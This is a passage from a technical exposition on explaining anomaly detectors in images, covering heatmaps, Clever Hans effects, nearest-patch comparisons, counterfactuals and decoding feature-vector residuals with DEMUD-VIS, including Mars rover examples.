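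$$R_p = \sum_i \frac{b_p w_{pi}}{\sum_q b_q w_{qi}}\,R_i.$$

In words, an input that supplied three quarters of a neuron's activation receives three quarters of that neuron's relevance.

This route goes through the coordinates of the embedding, so the heatmap might seem to depend on their arbitrary axes. For one common design it does not. If the score is the squared length of a vector $\varphi$, and a linear layer produces that vector, then coordinate $i$ passes on a relevance of $\varphi_i^2$ and the rule simplifies to

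$$R_p = b_p \sum_i w_{pi}\,\varphi_i.$$

The sum is an inner product of two vectors. Rotating the embedding rotates both vectors in the same way, so the sum does not change. A heatmap can therefore be informative even if no single coordinate of the embedding is.

Like the split over coordinates, this is only one of many ways to divide a score. In the lower layers, engineers can choose a version of the rule that favours positive contributions. Ruff and colleagues also point out that one detector can often be rewritten as several networks, and that the heatmap depends on which one the engineer uses. A heatmap is therefore worth checking with a rescoring test, for example by replacing the marked region with normal material and scoring the picture again.

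### Detectors that output a heatmap

*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) presents a detector whose output is already a heatmap, so its score does not have to be traced back to the input. An ordinary one-class network turns the whole picture into a single vector, and training moves the vectors of normal pictures close to a fixed centre. This detector uses only convolutions, which apply the same small filter everywhere, and pooling layers, which reduce the resolution. Its output is a coarse grid of values, each of which depends on a limited region of the picture.

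To get a heatmap at full resolution, the method spreads each value over its region as a smooth Gaussian blob. The rounded shapes come from this smoothing, so an inspector can't read the outline of the defect from the outline of a coloured area. The method determines how the output is divided among regions, but not which pixels within a region mattered.

*Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2024) also obtains a heatmap directly. Its detector for brain scans estimates how likely each patch is, given the patch's position and the general content of the scan. The data were 1,650 scans of typically developing children, with simulated lesions added to the test set. The detector found 83% of the lesions, and 96% of the regions it marked were lesions. These results are good, but simulated lesions may be easier to find than real ones.

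### Right for the wrong reason

Two detectors can flag the same anomaly because of different parts of the picture. Ruff and colleagues show this with MNIST-C, a set of handwritten digits with artificial corruptions. In one picture of a 1, the corruption inverts the pixels in two vertical stripes, one on the left and one on the right. All three detectors from the table above separate striped digits from clean ones perfectly (AUROC 100%).

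Their heatmaps are quite different, however. The kernel density estimator's heatmap covers the stripes but also parts of the digit. The autoencoder's is similar, with extra spots in the corners and on the digit. The one-class network's heatmap mostly shows vertical edges.

If the one-class network responds mainly to edges, it should do badly on corruptions that don't add any. The results on two other corruptions fit this. The network's AUROC was 13.7% on digits with altered brightness and 17.4% on digits behind artificial fog, both far worse than guessing, while the autoencoder reached 100% on both. The heatmaps for the striped digits had hinted at this difference, though the scores on those digits had not.

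Researchers call a correct result with an irrelevant cause a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's unintended gestures. To measure the effect, Kauffmann and colleagues used MNIST-C and MVTec-AD, a set of photographs of 15 industrial products and materials in which people have outlined the defects. For each detector and category, they took the AUROC and subtracted the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the true location of the anomaly, both treated as vectors of pixels. A result near 100 means that the detector finds the anomalies but the heatmap highlights other parts of the image.

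| Detector | Category | AUROC (%) | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-class network | Toothbrush | 96.4 | 76.0 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 95.0 | 69.1 |
| Kernel density estimator | Wood | 94.7 | 62.6 |

These are the worst categories for each detector, but some individual heatmaps look just as bad. One bottle had a large contamination in the middle, but the autoencoder's heatmap marked fine details near the rim. For an open zipper, the one-class network's heatmap mostly marked the line where the fabric meets the white background.

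The measure exaggerates the problem in some cases, though. If a heatmap marks only the rim of a defect, a tenth of the defect's area, its cosine similarity is √0.1, or about 0.32, and a detector with an AUROC of 96% would get a Clever Hans score of 64. A heatmap spread evenly over the whole picture would get the same score if the defect covered a tenth of the picture. The first detector responds to the defect but the second may not, so the score has to be read together with the heatmaps.

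Kauffmann and colleagues attribute the effect to the structure of the detectors rather than their training data. In a space with as many dimensions as a photograph has pixels, a new picture is at a similar distance from every training picture. The kernel density estimator then behaves much like a detector that measures the distance to the average picture. Every piece of wood has its own grain, so it differs from the average across its whole surface, and these differences can outweigh the one caused by a small hole. If this explanation is right, collecting more pictures of normal wood will not help much.

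They also averaged the three detectors' scores. The average had a lower AUROC than the one-class network, but its heatmaps overlapped with the defects more often than the individual detectors' heatmaps did.

Ruff and colleagues tried to repair the wood detector, whose heatmap for a board with a liquid stain marked the vertical grain instead of the stain. They changed the distance so that it first blurs the pictures horizontally, which weakens the grain but keeps the defects. The average similarity between heatmaps and defects rose only from 0.34 to 0.38, and the AUROC fell from 94.7% to 87%. They consider the lower AUROC more realistic because, in their view, a chance connection between grain and defects in the test pictures had raised the original detector's AUROC. This is plausible, but confirming it would require photographs of new boards.

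Detectors that use a learned feature space can also rely on irrelevant content. *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification* (2020) includes a detector based on a network trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated. On images of cats and dogs, it reached an AUROC of 86.1%, close to the best method's 89.6%, but its heatmaps suggested that it sometimes relied on irrelevant details, such as a human face in the background.

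### Missed defects after a change of resizing software

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested what harm such a flaw can do once a detector is in use. The figures below are from the preprint, but the study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to BIFOLD, the Berlin institute to which several of the researchers belong.

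The main detector, D2Neighbors, takes a soft minimum of the squared pixel distances to the normal training pictures. Despite its simplicity, it did well on five MVTec-AD categories: bottle, capsule, pill, toothbrush and wood. Its average F1 score on them was 0.92. (F1 combines the share of defects that raise an alarm with the share of alarms that are real defects, and 1 is perfect.)

Most of the relevance in the heatmaps was on the defects, which was fairly reassuring, but some was spread over the background, and the pixels alone did not show why. Kauffmann and colleagues then used the discrete cosine transform to rewrite each picture as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. This transform is a rotation, so it preserves squared distances, but it lets relevance propagation divide the score among wave patterns as well as pixels. The freedom to choose axes makes embeddings hard to read,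 but it helped here because each new axis stands for a pattern that people can describe. The unexplained background relevance came mostly from the finest patterns.

To test this, Kauffmann and colleagues changed how they shrank the large MVTec-AD photographs to the 224 by 224 pixels the detector uses. They first used a fast method that keeps a lot of jagged fine detail, then switched to a better one that smooths it out. The second method produced higher-quality pictures of the same parts and defects.

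| Detector | F1, old resizing | F1, new resizing |
|---|---|---|
| D2Neighbors | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| D2Neighbors with blur | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| PatchCore with blur | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The share of defects that D2Neighbors missed rose from 4% to 26%. All the scores were lower without the fine detail, so more defective parts stayed below the threshold. Resetting the threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but a factory would first have to notice the problem. PatchCore, which compares learned features, also lost accuracy.

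Blurring the pictures before they reached the detector removed almost all of the loss, which is good evidence that fine detail caused it. Kauffmann and colleagues found further evidence when they added up plain differences instead of squared ones, which gives many small background differences more weight. The F1 score fell even further, from 0.93 to 0.74. The five categories are the ones on which the simple detector did best, so they are not a random sample.

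### Where, but not what

A heatmap shows where the relevance is but not which property of the region produced it. A marked spot on a metal part could be due to a scratch, a stain, a reflection or, as with D2Neighbors, noise that nobody can see. An inspector will probably assume that the most visible of these raised the score, whether or not it did.

Heatmaps work even less well when the anomaly is that something is missing. Ruff and colleagues ask what would explain the score of an all-black picture if the normal data are handwritten digits. In a detector that compares pixels, the nearest normal pictures would be those with the least ink, so the heatmap would probably show the outline of a thin 1. That would suggest that a 1 is missing, although any digit would have made the picture normal. If a neural network computes the features, the basic propagation rule multiplies each input by its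 weight, so a black pixel, whose value is zero, receives no relevance.

MVTec LOCO, another set of industrial photographs, contains many such "logical" anomalies, in which every part may look normal by itself but the parts together break a rule. One category shows a box with compartments that should each hold one pushpin. If a compartment is empty, a heatmap can at least mark it. Another category shows a transparent bag that should contain a fixed set of loose screws, nuts and washers. If a washer is missing, there is no particular place where it should have been. A detector that scores each patch separately may have nothing to mark, since every patch of the bag has a close match among the normal patches.

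Sometimes the anomaly is a relation between two parts of an image. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a brown right eye, which is typical by itself but atypical in a face with a black left eye. Their detector can take such context into account when it scores a patch, but its heatmap can only mark one eye or both, so the inspector has to work out that the eyes don't match.

### The nearest normal patch

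It is easier to see what is unusual about a region with a normal example next to it. PatchCore provides one as part of its scoring rule. It takes features for each patch of a picture from two neighbouring middle layers of a fixed, pre-trained network and compares them with a memory bank of patches from normal pictures. The score is

$$s(x) = \max_k \min_j \lVert \varphi_k(x) - u_j \rVert,$$

where $\varphi_k(x)$ is the feature vector of patch $k$ and $u_j$ is a stored vector. The detector finds the closest stored vector for each patch, and the patch with the largest remaining distance determines the score of the picture. An engineer who keeps a record of where each stored vector came from can show the inspector that patch and its nearest normal counterpart side by side. This is a faithful explanation, because the distance between the two is the score.

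A rescoring test can be confusing when the score is the maximum patch distance. Suppose a part has two scratches, the first at a distance of 9 and the second at 7, and all other patches are below 3. The score stays at 9 if an engineer retouches only the second scratch, and falls to 7 if she retouches only the first. Neither result means that the part has only one defect.

Matching against the memory bank also doesn't depend on location, so the counterpart can come from a different area of the object. A normal piece of label in the wrong place may match a stored patch perfectly and get a low score. As Sivaprasad and Fritz note, PatchCore stores only a subset of the normal patches to save time and memory. The patch shown may therefore not be the most similar one in the normal pictures.

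The encoder also determines which picture counts as nearest, and people may judge similarity differently. Kauffmann and colleagues (2024) used BiLRP, a variant of relevance propagation that explains the similarity of two pictures. It divides the inner product of their embeddings among pairs of regions, one from each picture, and draws lines joining the regions in the pairs that contribute most. PubMedCLIP, an encoder for medical pictures, placed X-rays of COVID-19 patients close together, and BiLRP attributed this to text printed on the X-rays. The general-purpose encoder CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. When the researchers inserted the logo into every picture, the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

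An inspector who sees two such pictures without the lines would naturally compare the lungs or the trucks, and could misread the pair even though it is the right one to show. Researchers have also used sparse features to try to name what differs between a patch and its counterpart.

### Repaired pictures

The nearest stored example usually differs from the flagged one in many harmless ways, such as lighting or, in a brain scan, the shape of the patient's head. A repaired picture avoids these differences because it shows the same object without the anomaly. Subtracting it from the original gives a heatmap.

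An autoencoder produces a repaired picture in one pass. It is trained only on normal pictures, in the hope that it will rebuild an abnormal one as if it were normal. Mahmood and colleagues point out that no reconstruction is perfect, so the difference between the input and its reconstruction also marks many normal regions. They add that as autoencoders improve, they also reproduce anomalies more accurately, and the anomalies then disappear from the difference.

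The rock example illustrates the second drawback. With one direction of variation, the model rebuilt the wet rock as (13, 54, 2), so only the water value differed. Suppose the geologist wants more accurate reconstructions and adds a second direction, along which water varies slightly in normal rocks. The model can now rebuild the wet rock exactly, as (13, 54, 7), even if no normal rock contained nearly that much water. The residual is then zero, so it can't explain why the rock is anomalous.

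The same problem seems to occur with industrial photographs. Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) report that the heatmap marked the rim of the bottle because the autoencoder reproduced the contamination more easily than some of the normal patterns near the rim. On carpets, metal nuts, toothbrushes and zippers, the autoencoder's AUROC was below 50%, so it tended to reconstruct defective items more accurately than intact ones. A repaired picture from such a model would be misleading because it would show the defect as part of the normal object.

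Newer methods use generative models, which learn what normal pictures look like and can then change a picture step by step until it looks normal. Mahmood and colleagues divide these methods into two groups. The first hides one region at a time and fills it in from its surroundings, which can locate a small anomaly more precisely. The second starts from the whole picture and is better suited to anomalies that affect all of it. Many of these methods use diffusion models, which add noise to the picture and then remove it in small steps. The noise must be enough to remove the anomaly, but too much makes the model also replace normal details specific to the patient or part.

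If the score is the difference between the original and the repaired picture, comparing them shows what produced the score, even when the repair is poor. If the alarm came from another detector, such as PatchCore, the repaired picture only suggests a possible cause. The engineer can check it by scoring the repaired picture with that detector. If the score stays high, the repair did not remove whatever caused it.

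### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation includes this check. It changes the anomaly until the detector gives it a normal score, then presents the change as the reason for the alarm. For the wet rock and the model with one direction of variation, suppose the threshold is a reconstruction error of 1. No change to iron and silica can bring the error below 5 while the water stays at 7. Any counterfactual has to lower the water to 3 or less, which supports the reading "more water than expected".

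With the nearest-neighbour detector, the same rock has several counterfactuals. Suppose that its memory bank contains (10, 50, 2) and (16, 58, 2) and that its threshold is a distance of 5. Each of the following rocks is just normal enough:

- (13, 54, 2), with less water
- (10, 50, 7), with less iron and silica
- (16, 58, 7), with more iron and silica

A geologist who saw only one counterfactual would get an incomplete explanation, possibly the opposite of the one a colleague got, so it is better to generate several for each anomaly.

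Counterfactuals are much harder to produce for pictures. Ruff and colleagues describe adversarial attacks, in which a change too small to see makes a classifier label a picture of a dog "cat". A search for the smallest change that lowers an anomaly score may likewise produce a picture that looks identical to the original but is no longer flagged. This explanation would be faithful, since the change does lower the score, but nobody could learn anything about the object from it. A generator that has learned to produce realistic pictures can prevent this by allowing only visible and plausible changes. But a powerful generator could also replace the flagged part with a different normal one, which would lower the score but explain very little. The method therefore has to keep the change small as well as realistic, and the balance between the two partly determines which explanation the inspector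 sees.

### Novel content that the encoder does not represent

All these explanations start from a high score, so they are no help with anomalies that the encoder barely represents. Such an anomaly gets a low score, and nobody asks for an explanation of it. Sivaprasad and Fritz's method, which measures how much of a picture the encoder used, is an attempt to catch these cases. It computes

$$A(x) = F(x) + w\,G(x), \qquad G(x) = 1-\cos\angle\bigl(\theta(x),\,x\bigr).$$

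The term $F(x)$ sums the distances to the two nearest normal vectors, $G(x)$ grows with the angle between the picture and the network's linear map $\theta(x)$, and the weight $w$ balances the two terms.

The paper's abstract reports up to 40% fewer false negatives, which are missed anomalies, but the description of the experiment reports about 40% fewer false positives, which would normally mean false alarms. This is probably a matter of wording, because a caption elsewhere in the paper uses "false positives" for airplanes whose anomaly scores are too low. A more serious limitation is that Sivaprasad and Fritz let an oracle pick the best threshold for each class, which requires knowing the right answers in advance. A factory would have to set its threshold without those answers, so its improvement could well be smaller.

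The benefit also varies between classes. One test used each class of pictures in turn as the normal data and took the anomalies from the most similar class in another dataset. The accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 when dogs were normal and wolves were anomalies, but stayed at 0.83 when trucks were normal and pickup trucks were anomalies.

The map $\theta(x)$ can also serve as an explanation, because it has the same shape as the picture and can be displayed as an image. Anything in the picture that is missing from the map may be the novel content. However, $G(x)$ does not compare the picture with normal examples, and an encoder may also leave parts of normal pictures unused, such as an irrelevant background. An inspector would need to see the maps of a few normal pictures before concluding that the unused part makes this one unusual.

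## Turning a feature vector back into a picture

Unlike a heatmap, the residual contains information about which property of a region raised the score, but its numbers are unlabeled. One way to interpret them might be inversion, which reverses the encoder's process by turning the detector's vectors back into pictures. A picture of the residual might show people directly what was new.

Many different pictures have nearly the same feature vector, so an encoder cannot simply be run backwards. Which picture an inversion method produces depends on what it minimises.

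### Searching for a picture with the right vector

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the picture's vector is close to a given one. If $x$ is the given vector and $\Phi(y)$ is the encoder's vector for a picture $y$, they look for the picture that minimises

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(y)-x\rVert^2}{\lVert x\rVert^2}+\lambda R(y).$$

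The first term measures how badly the two vectors match. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises pictures that don't look like photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The search uses gradient descent, which calculates how the sum would respond to a small change in each pixel and then adjusts all the pixels slightly to lower the sum.

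They tried this with 100 photographs on every layer of a copy of AlexNet. The remaining mismatch rarely exceeded 20% of the average distance between the vectors of two photographs. Pictures from the convolutional layers were faithful but became fuzzier in deeper layers. Pictures from the last few layers contained parts similar to those in the original, but often in the wrong places. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced a picture with several flamingos in different positions and sizes.

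Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained five visibly different pictures from one vector of 1,000 numbers, all practically equivalent to the network. When they made the penalty much weaker, the vectors still matched very closely, but the pictures barely resembled anything in nature. A good match in feature space therefore doesn't guarantee a useful picture.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict a picture from its vector. Their decoder $D$ minimises the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and those of the prediction:

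$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-D(\Phi(y))\rVert^2.$$

The best prediction is the average of all natural pictures that could have produced the vector, weighted by how likely each one is. If half of the pictures with a certain vector have a dark spot on the left and half have one on the right, the decoder should output two faint spots. Blur therefore shows which details the vector does not determine.

Decoding takes about 5 milliseconds per picture, compared with 6 seconds for the search. From the last layers of AlexNet, the search produced sharper pictures than the decoder, but with completely wrong colours and positions. The decoder's pictures were blurry but had the right colours and roughly the right layout. When Dosovitskiy and Brox recoloured a photograph of a red apple to make it green or blue, the decoder recovered the colour from the final layer's 1,000 class values. So a property missing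 from an inverted picture may still be present in the feature vector, and a different inversion method might show it.

The decoder can also add properties that the vector does not contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on hand-designed features computed from black-and-white pictures. The results often had green grass and blue sky because the decoders had learned what outdoor photographs usually look like, but the guessed colour was sometimes wrong.

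The score and the picture can also depend on different aspects of a vector. In fc6, the first of AlexNet's last three layers, replacing all the positive values with a single constant hardly changed the decoded picture, but it does change the distances a detector uses to compute its score.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, reduced the blur by comparing pictures through the features of a network as well as pixel by pixel. Squared pixel difference counts every misplaced blade of grass as an error, even though viewers don't care exactly where each blade is, so the safest prediction is a green smear. For the third part of the loss, another network learns to tell decoded pictures from real photographs, and the decoder learns to make this difficult. The resulting pictures look sharp and natural, but the decoder is no longer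 trained to predict the average, so a sharp detail is weaker evidence that the vector determined it.

### DEMUD-VIS

Lee and Wagstaff (2019), in *Visualizing Image Content to Explain Novel Image Discovery*, combined this decoder with DEMUD, the novelty detector that had explained Mars spectra through their residuals. The combined method, DEMUD-VIS, extends the system that the same two researchers presented in 2018. In the version revised in 2022, it works as follows:

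1. Resize each picture to 227 by 227 pixels, pass it through an image classifier called CaffeNet, and record the vector at one of its last three layers. Layers fc6 and fc7 give 4,096 numbers each, and fc8 gives 1,000, one for each class that CaffeNet can recognise.
2. As in the original DEMUD, fit a model to the pictures selected so far, using singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the principal directions, and select the remaining picture with the longest residual.
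3. Decode the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ into a picture of what the model expected, and the residual $r$ into a picture of what was new.
4. Add the selected picture to the model and repeat from step 2.

After two selections, the model consists of the mean of two vectors and the direction that joins them. The reconstruction of the third picture is therefore the point closest to its vector on the line through the first two, $\hat{x} = x_1 + t(x_2 - x_1)$. This point is a mixture of the two earlier pictures, and later reconstructions mix more of them.

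Decoders seem to work well on mixtures of feature vectors. When Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded points between the fc6 vectors of two photographs, one photograph changed smoothly into the other. When they did the same with a convolutional layer, they got only one picture laid over the other.

### Two repairs for residuals

The residual is a much stranger input for a decoder. Its formula can be written as

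$$r = (x-\mu) - UU^{\mathsf T}(x-\mu),$$

which shows that the mean has dropped out and that $U^{\mathsf T}r = 0$, so nothing remains along the directions the model knows. Vectors of real photographs contain both. In the rock example, the residual was (0, 0, 5). Read as the composition of a rock, this would be 5% water with no iron or silica at all.

To get usable pictures from residuals, Lee and Wagstaff had to record CaffeNet's vectors before a ReLU replaced their negative numbers with zero, and train a new decoder on them. The existing decoder took vectors after the ReLU, but in a residual a negative number means "less than expected". If a rock with the composition (13, 54, 0) has the residual (0, 0, −2), a ReLU would replace the −2, which represents missing water, with zero. Passing the −2 to the old decoder would not have helped much, because its training data contained no negative numbers.

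Residuals from fc7 then decoded successfully, but some of those from fc6 and fc8 still gave blank or unrecognisable pictures. As the second repair, Lee and Wagstaff added the same number to every coordinate, so that the residual's average value equalled that of the selected picture's vector:

$$r_{\text{shifted}} = r + (\bar{x}-\bar{r})\,\mathbf{1}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{r}$ are the averages over the coordinates, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. For the wet rock, these averages are about 24.7 and 1.7, so the shift adds 23 and gives (23, 23, 28). Water is still 5 higher than the other two coordinates. The values are now closer in size to those found in rocks, but the shifted vector is still very different from the rock on the table.

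This practical repair was enough for fc6 but did not fully fix fc8, and the resulting picture shows the residual plus an added constant. Because a decoder is not linear, $D(x-\hat{x})$ also generally differs from $D(x)-D(\hat{x})$, the difference between the two decoded pictures. Dosovitskiy and Brox obtained fairly realistic pictures from random fc6 vectors, so a decoded picture can look natural even when its input is not the feature vector of any photograph.

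### A daisy, a school bus and a dusty sensor

One of Lee and Wagstaff's datasets contains 445 pictures from ten classes of mostly yellow objects, including bananas, lemons, corn and school buses. They chose it so that the detector would have to find differences other than colour. With fc7 features, the third selection was a yellow daisy with a dark centre. The decoded reconstruction looks like a pile of lemons, because lemons were the closest colour match among the earlier selections. The decoded residual shows the dark centre and the fine lines radiating through the petals, with very little yellow.

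One possible reading of these two pictures is that yellow was expected, but the dark centre and the petals were not. Wagstaff and Lee tried the same kind of explanation in 2018 with pixel values instead of learned features. For a similar yellow flower, almost every pixel appeared as new, which made the selection hard to understand.

As with the glass fragments, the explanation depends on the items selected earlier. With fc6 features, the third selection was a school bus, after a lemon and a daisy. The reconstruction of the bus blended the lemon and daisy into something of roughly the right colour, and the residual showed the windows, wheels and stop sign in washed-out tones.

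A more useful example comes from 6,712 pictures taken by the Curiosity rover. DEMUD's second selection was a picture of an ultraviolet sensor on the rover, taken on the 36th Martian day of the mission. Its fifteenth showed the same sensor 772 Martian days later, covered in dust. The reconstruction of the later picture shows the sensor clean, and the residual emphasises the darker, dirtier surface. DEMUD had no information about dates, so a person had to infer that dust had settled in the meantime. The pictures support only the conclusion that the sensor looked darker than before.

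CaffeNet was trained only on pictures taken on Earth and often classified the rover's wheels as waffle irons, but its feature vectors were still useful for telling the Mars pictures apart.

Residuals are easiest to read when most of the picture is familiar. Lee and Wagstaff reversed DEMUD's normal rule and selected the yellow picture with the smallest error each time. After 14 selections, half of them pictures of rapeseed, the decoded residual of a new rapeseed picture contained only a tree at the top left, because the model reproduced everything else. Under the normal rule, almost everything is new in the first few rounds, so the residual looks much like the original picture. Lee and Wagstaff found that changes of colour and texture showed up clearly, while a new pose or time of day was hard to show separately from the object.

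### The best layer for detection gave poor pictures

Lee and Wagstaff measured detection by how quickly the selections covered all the classes in a dataset. Only the researchers knew the class labels. If $C_i$ is the number of classes found after $i$ selections, $c$ is the number of classes and $t$ is the number of selections, the result is

$$100 \times \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t} C_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{c} i + c\,(t-c)}.$$

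The denominator is the total for a perfect detector, which finds a new class with every selection until none are left. Suppose there are three classes and four selections. A perfect detector gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9. One that finds the third class only on its fourth selection gets 1 + 2 + 2 + 3 = 8, or 89% of the perfect total.

| Dataset | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
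| ImageNet, 20 classes of equal size | 86.36 | 87.93 | 94.13 | 83.06 |
| ImageNet, ten classes with one picture each | 69.09 | 72.32 | 84.08 | 63.46 |
| ImageNet, yellow objects | 89.84 | 84.13 | 93.33 | 79.19 |
| Mars | 91.51 | 92.56 | 93.75 | 75.97 |
| Stonefly larvae | 67.59 | 83.95 | 95.37 | 80.09 |

Layer fc8 performed best every time, but its decoded pictures were poor. For a picture of rapeseed, the reconstruction showed a badly deformed school bus, and the residual was blurred and inaccurate. Layer fc6 gave the clearest pictures. Lee and Wagstaff acknowledge this trade-off and used fc6 for most of their examples.

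On the stonefly dataset, DEMUD did worse with fc6 features than random selection did. The dataset has 1,362 microscope pictures of nine kinds of larvae that even trained experts find hard to distinguish. Averaged over the 40 selections, DEMUD had found 5.5 of the nine kinds with fc6 and 7.7 with fc8, compared with 6.5 for random selection. One likely reason is that fc6 retains more information about position and pose, so DEMUD may have selected insects of the same kind lying at different angles.

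However, the measure counts only new classes. The dusty sensor did not count because its class had already appeared, although a rover team might find it more interesting than many new classes. Each result also comes from a single run on one set of pictures. The small differences on Mars could easily be due to chance, but the gap of almost 28 points on the stoneflies is harder to explain that way.

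Lee and Wagstaff also compared DEMUD with an SVD model of the whole dataset, which did worse than random selection on nearly every dataset with every CaffeNet layer. But they kept the maximum number of directions in both methods. With that many directions, an SVD model fitted to all the pictures can reproduce each one almost exactly, so its errors should be little more than rounding noise, and random selection is the more informative comparison.

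Selecting with fc8 and explaining with fc6 would produce a picture of a residual that had no part in the selection, and the residuals in the two layers may not reflect the same unusual content. Layer fc7 looks like a better compromise. It beat random selection on all five datasets, its explanation of the daisy was easy to interpret, and its residuals decoded well without the shift.

In 2018, Wagstaff and Lee were more optimistic and concluded that explainable results and the best detection could be had together. Their own results already gave some reason for doubt. They illustrated the explanation of the flower with fc6, but on the balanced ImageNet set fc6 scored 96.27, slightly below random selection at 96.35, while fc8 reached 98.55. On the unbalanced set the gap was wider, with 69.43 for fc6 and 81.98 for fc8. The claim holds up better for the Mars pictures, where fc7 came first with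 92.75. (These scores cover 300 selections and a different number of directions, so they are not directly comparable with the table above.)

Lee and Wagstaff also ran a user study of the pictures, with mixed results.

### Decoders for current encoders

CaffeNet, which is nearly identical to AlexNet from 2012, is now outdated. Lee and Wagstaff suggested replacing it with a more advanced network. Many current detectors use large transformer encoders that divide a picture into patches and produce one vector for each.

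Researchers have recently built good decoders for such encoders, but to generate pictures rather than explain anomalies. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) left the encoder unchanged and trained only a decoder. Its loss has the same three terms as DEMUD-VIS's: a pixel difference, a difference between network features, and a term from a second network trained to detect decoded pictures. They tested three encoders: DINOv2, which is trained on pictures without labels; SigLIP2, which is trained on pictures with captions, as CLIP is; and MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

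| Encoder | Reconstruction error (rFID, lower is better) | Classification accuracy from its vectors |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.16 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2 | 0.49 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.53 | 79.1% |
| SD-VAE | 0.62 | 8.0% |

SD-VAE, in the last row for comparison, is a widely used autoencoder trained specifically to compress and rebuild pictures. Reconstructions from all three frozen encoders were better than SD-VAE's, so these encoders keep far more visual detail than many researchers had assumed.

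The input to these decoders is much larger than a CaffeNet vector. For a 256 by 256 pixel picture, the encoder produces 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in total, as many as the picture has colour values. CaffeNet's fc6 vector has only 4,096 numbers for a picture with about 155,000 colour values.

The error measure can also be low even when individual pictures differ from their originals in detail, because it compares the overall statistics of the decoded pictures with those of the originals. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also reports PSNR, which compares each picture with its own original pixel by pixel. The standard version of the method reached 18.93 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the brightness range and could easily hide a faint scratch.

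Singh and colleagues reduced the error to about 4.5% (27.03 decibels) without retraining their encoder, the newer DINOv3. They summed the patch vectors from the last 23 of its 24 layers instead of using only the final layer's. Earlier layers retain texture and geometry that the final layer partly loses. They also tested both versions in a system that predicts what a moving robot's camera will see next. With the final layer alone, the number of windows on a building could change between consecutive frames, while the summed layers preserved the scene much better.

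The trade-off between detection and legibility may therefore be less severe with current encoders. Summing the layers barely changed classification accuracy, which was 85.24% compared with 85.39% for the final layer alone. But classifying images differs from detecting anomalies, and the sum changes all the distances that a score depends on. An engineer would have to run the detector on the summed vectors too, to measure its accuracy and make sure the pictures explain its actual scores.

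Zheng and colleagues found that a decoder trained only on vectors of real pictures did less well on the slightly inaccurate vectors from an image generator. Adding random noise to the vectors during training reduced the error for generated pictures from 4.81 to 4.28, but slightly increased the error for reconstructions of real pictures, from 0.49 to 0.57. The noise prepares a decoder for small deviations from real vectors. A residual, which lacks the mean and all the familiar directions, is probably too far from real vectors for noise alone to help.

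With patch vectors, an engineer could avoid decoding the residual by decoding the picture twice, once from its original vectors and once with the flagged patches' vectors replaced by their reconstructions. Comparing the two results would show what the model predicted in those patches, and both inputs would be much closer than the residual to the decoder's training data. The decoder would still not have been trained on combinations of original and reconstructed vectors, so the idea needs testing.

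### One vector for the whole picture

These results do not carry over to detectors that compare a single vector per picture. Encoders such as DINOv2 and CLIP can also summarise the whole picture in one pooled vector. A pooled vector of 768 numbers is 256 times smaller than the full set of patch vectors.

AlexNet gives an idea of how much detail is lost when one vector summarises a whole picture. Its last convolutional layer still has a grid of positions, while fc6 is a single vector. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the reconstruction error roughly doubled from the first to the second. The smaller number of values explained only part of the increase, because vectors of the same size gave much better pictures when the encoder was trained together with the decoder. Much of the loss therefore came from training AlexNet to classify. DINOv2 and CLIP aren't trained to reconstruct pictures either,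 so a decoder for their pooled vectors should recover the kind of object and perhaps the main colours and layout, but probably not a small defect.

Some systems average the patch vectors to get the pooled vector. If a scratch moves one patch vector by a distance of 9 and leaves the other 255 unchanged, the average moves by only about 0.035. The scratch then barely affects the score, and a decoder has almost no information from which to reconstruct it.

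## What a reconstructed picture proves about the reason for a score

When Lee and Wagstaff decoded the residual of a yellow daisy, the picture showed a dark centre and very little yellow. The obvious reading is that the dark centre raised the daisy's novelty score. That reading follows from the picture only if four premises hold:

1. The dark centre in the picture came from the feature vector and not from the photographs used to train the decoder.
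2. The vector is of a kind that the decoder can handle.
3. The dark centre produced the score, or at least a large part of it.
4. Other viewers would also see a dark centre in the picture.

If any of these four premises is false, the picture no longer supports the reading, although the reading may still be true. An engineer who is 85% sure of each premise, given the ones before it, should be only about 52% sure that all four are true (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52).

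### How much a picture changes the odds

A decoder may show a dark centre because the vector carries one, or it may show one anyway. Write $V$ for "the vector carries a dark centre" and $A$ for "the picture shows one". Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(V\mid A)}{P(\neg V\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid V)}{P(A\mid \neg V)}\times\frac{P(V)}{P(\neg V)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which the picture multiplies the odds.

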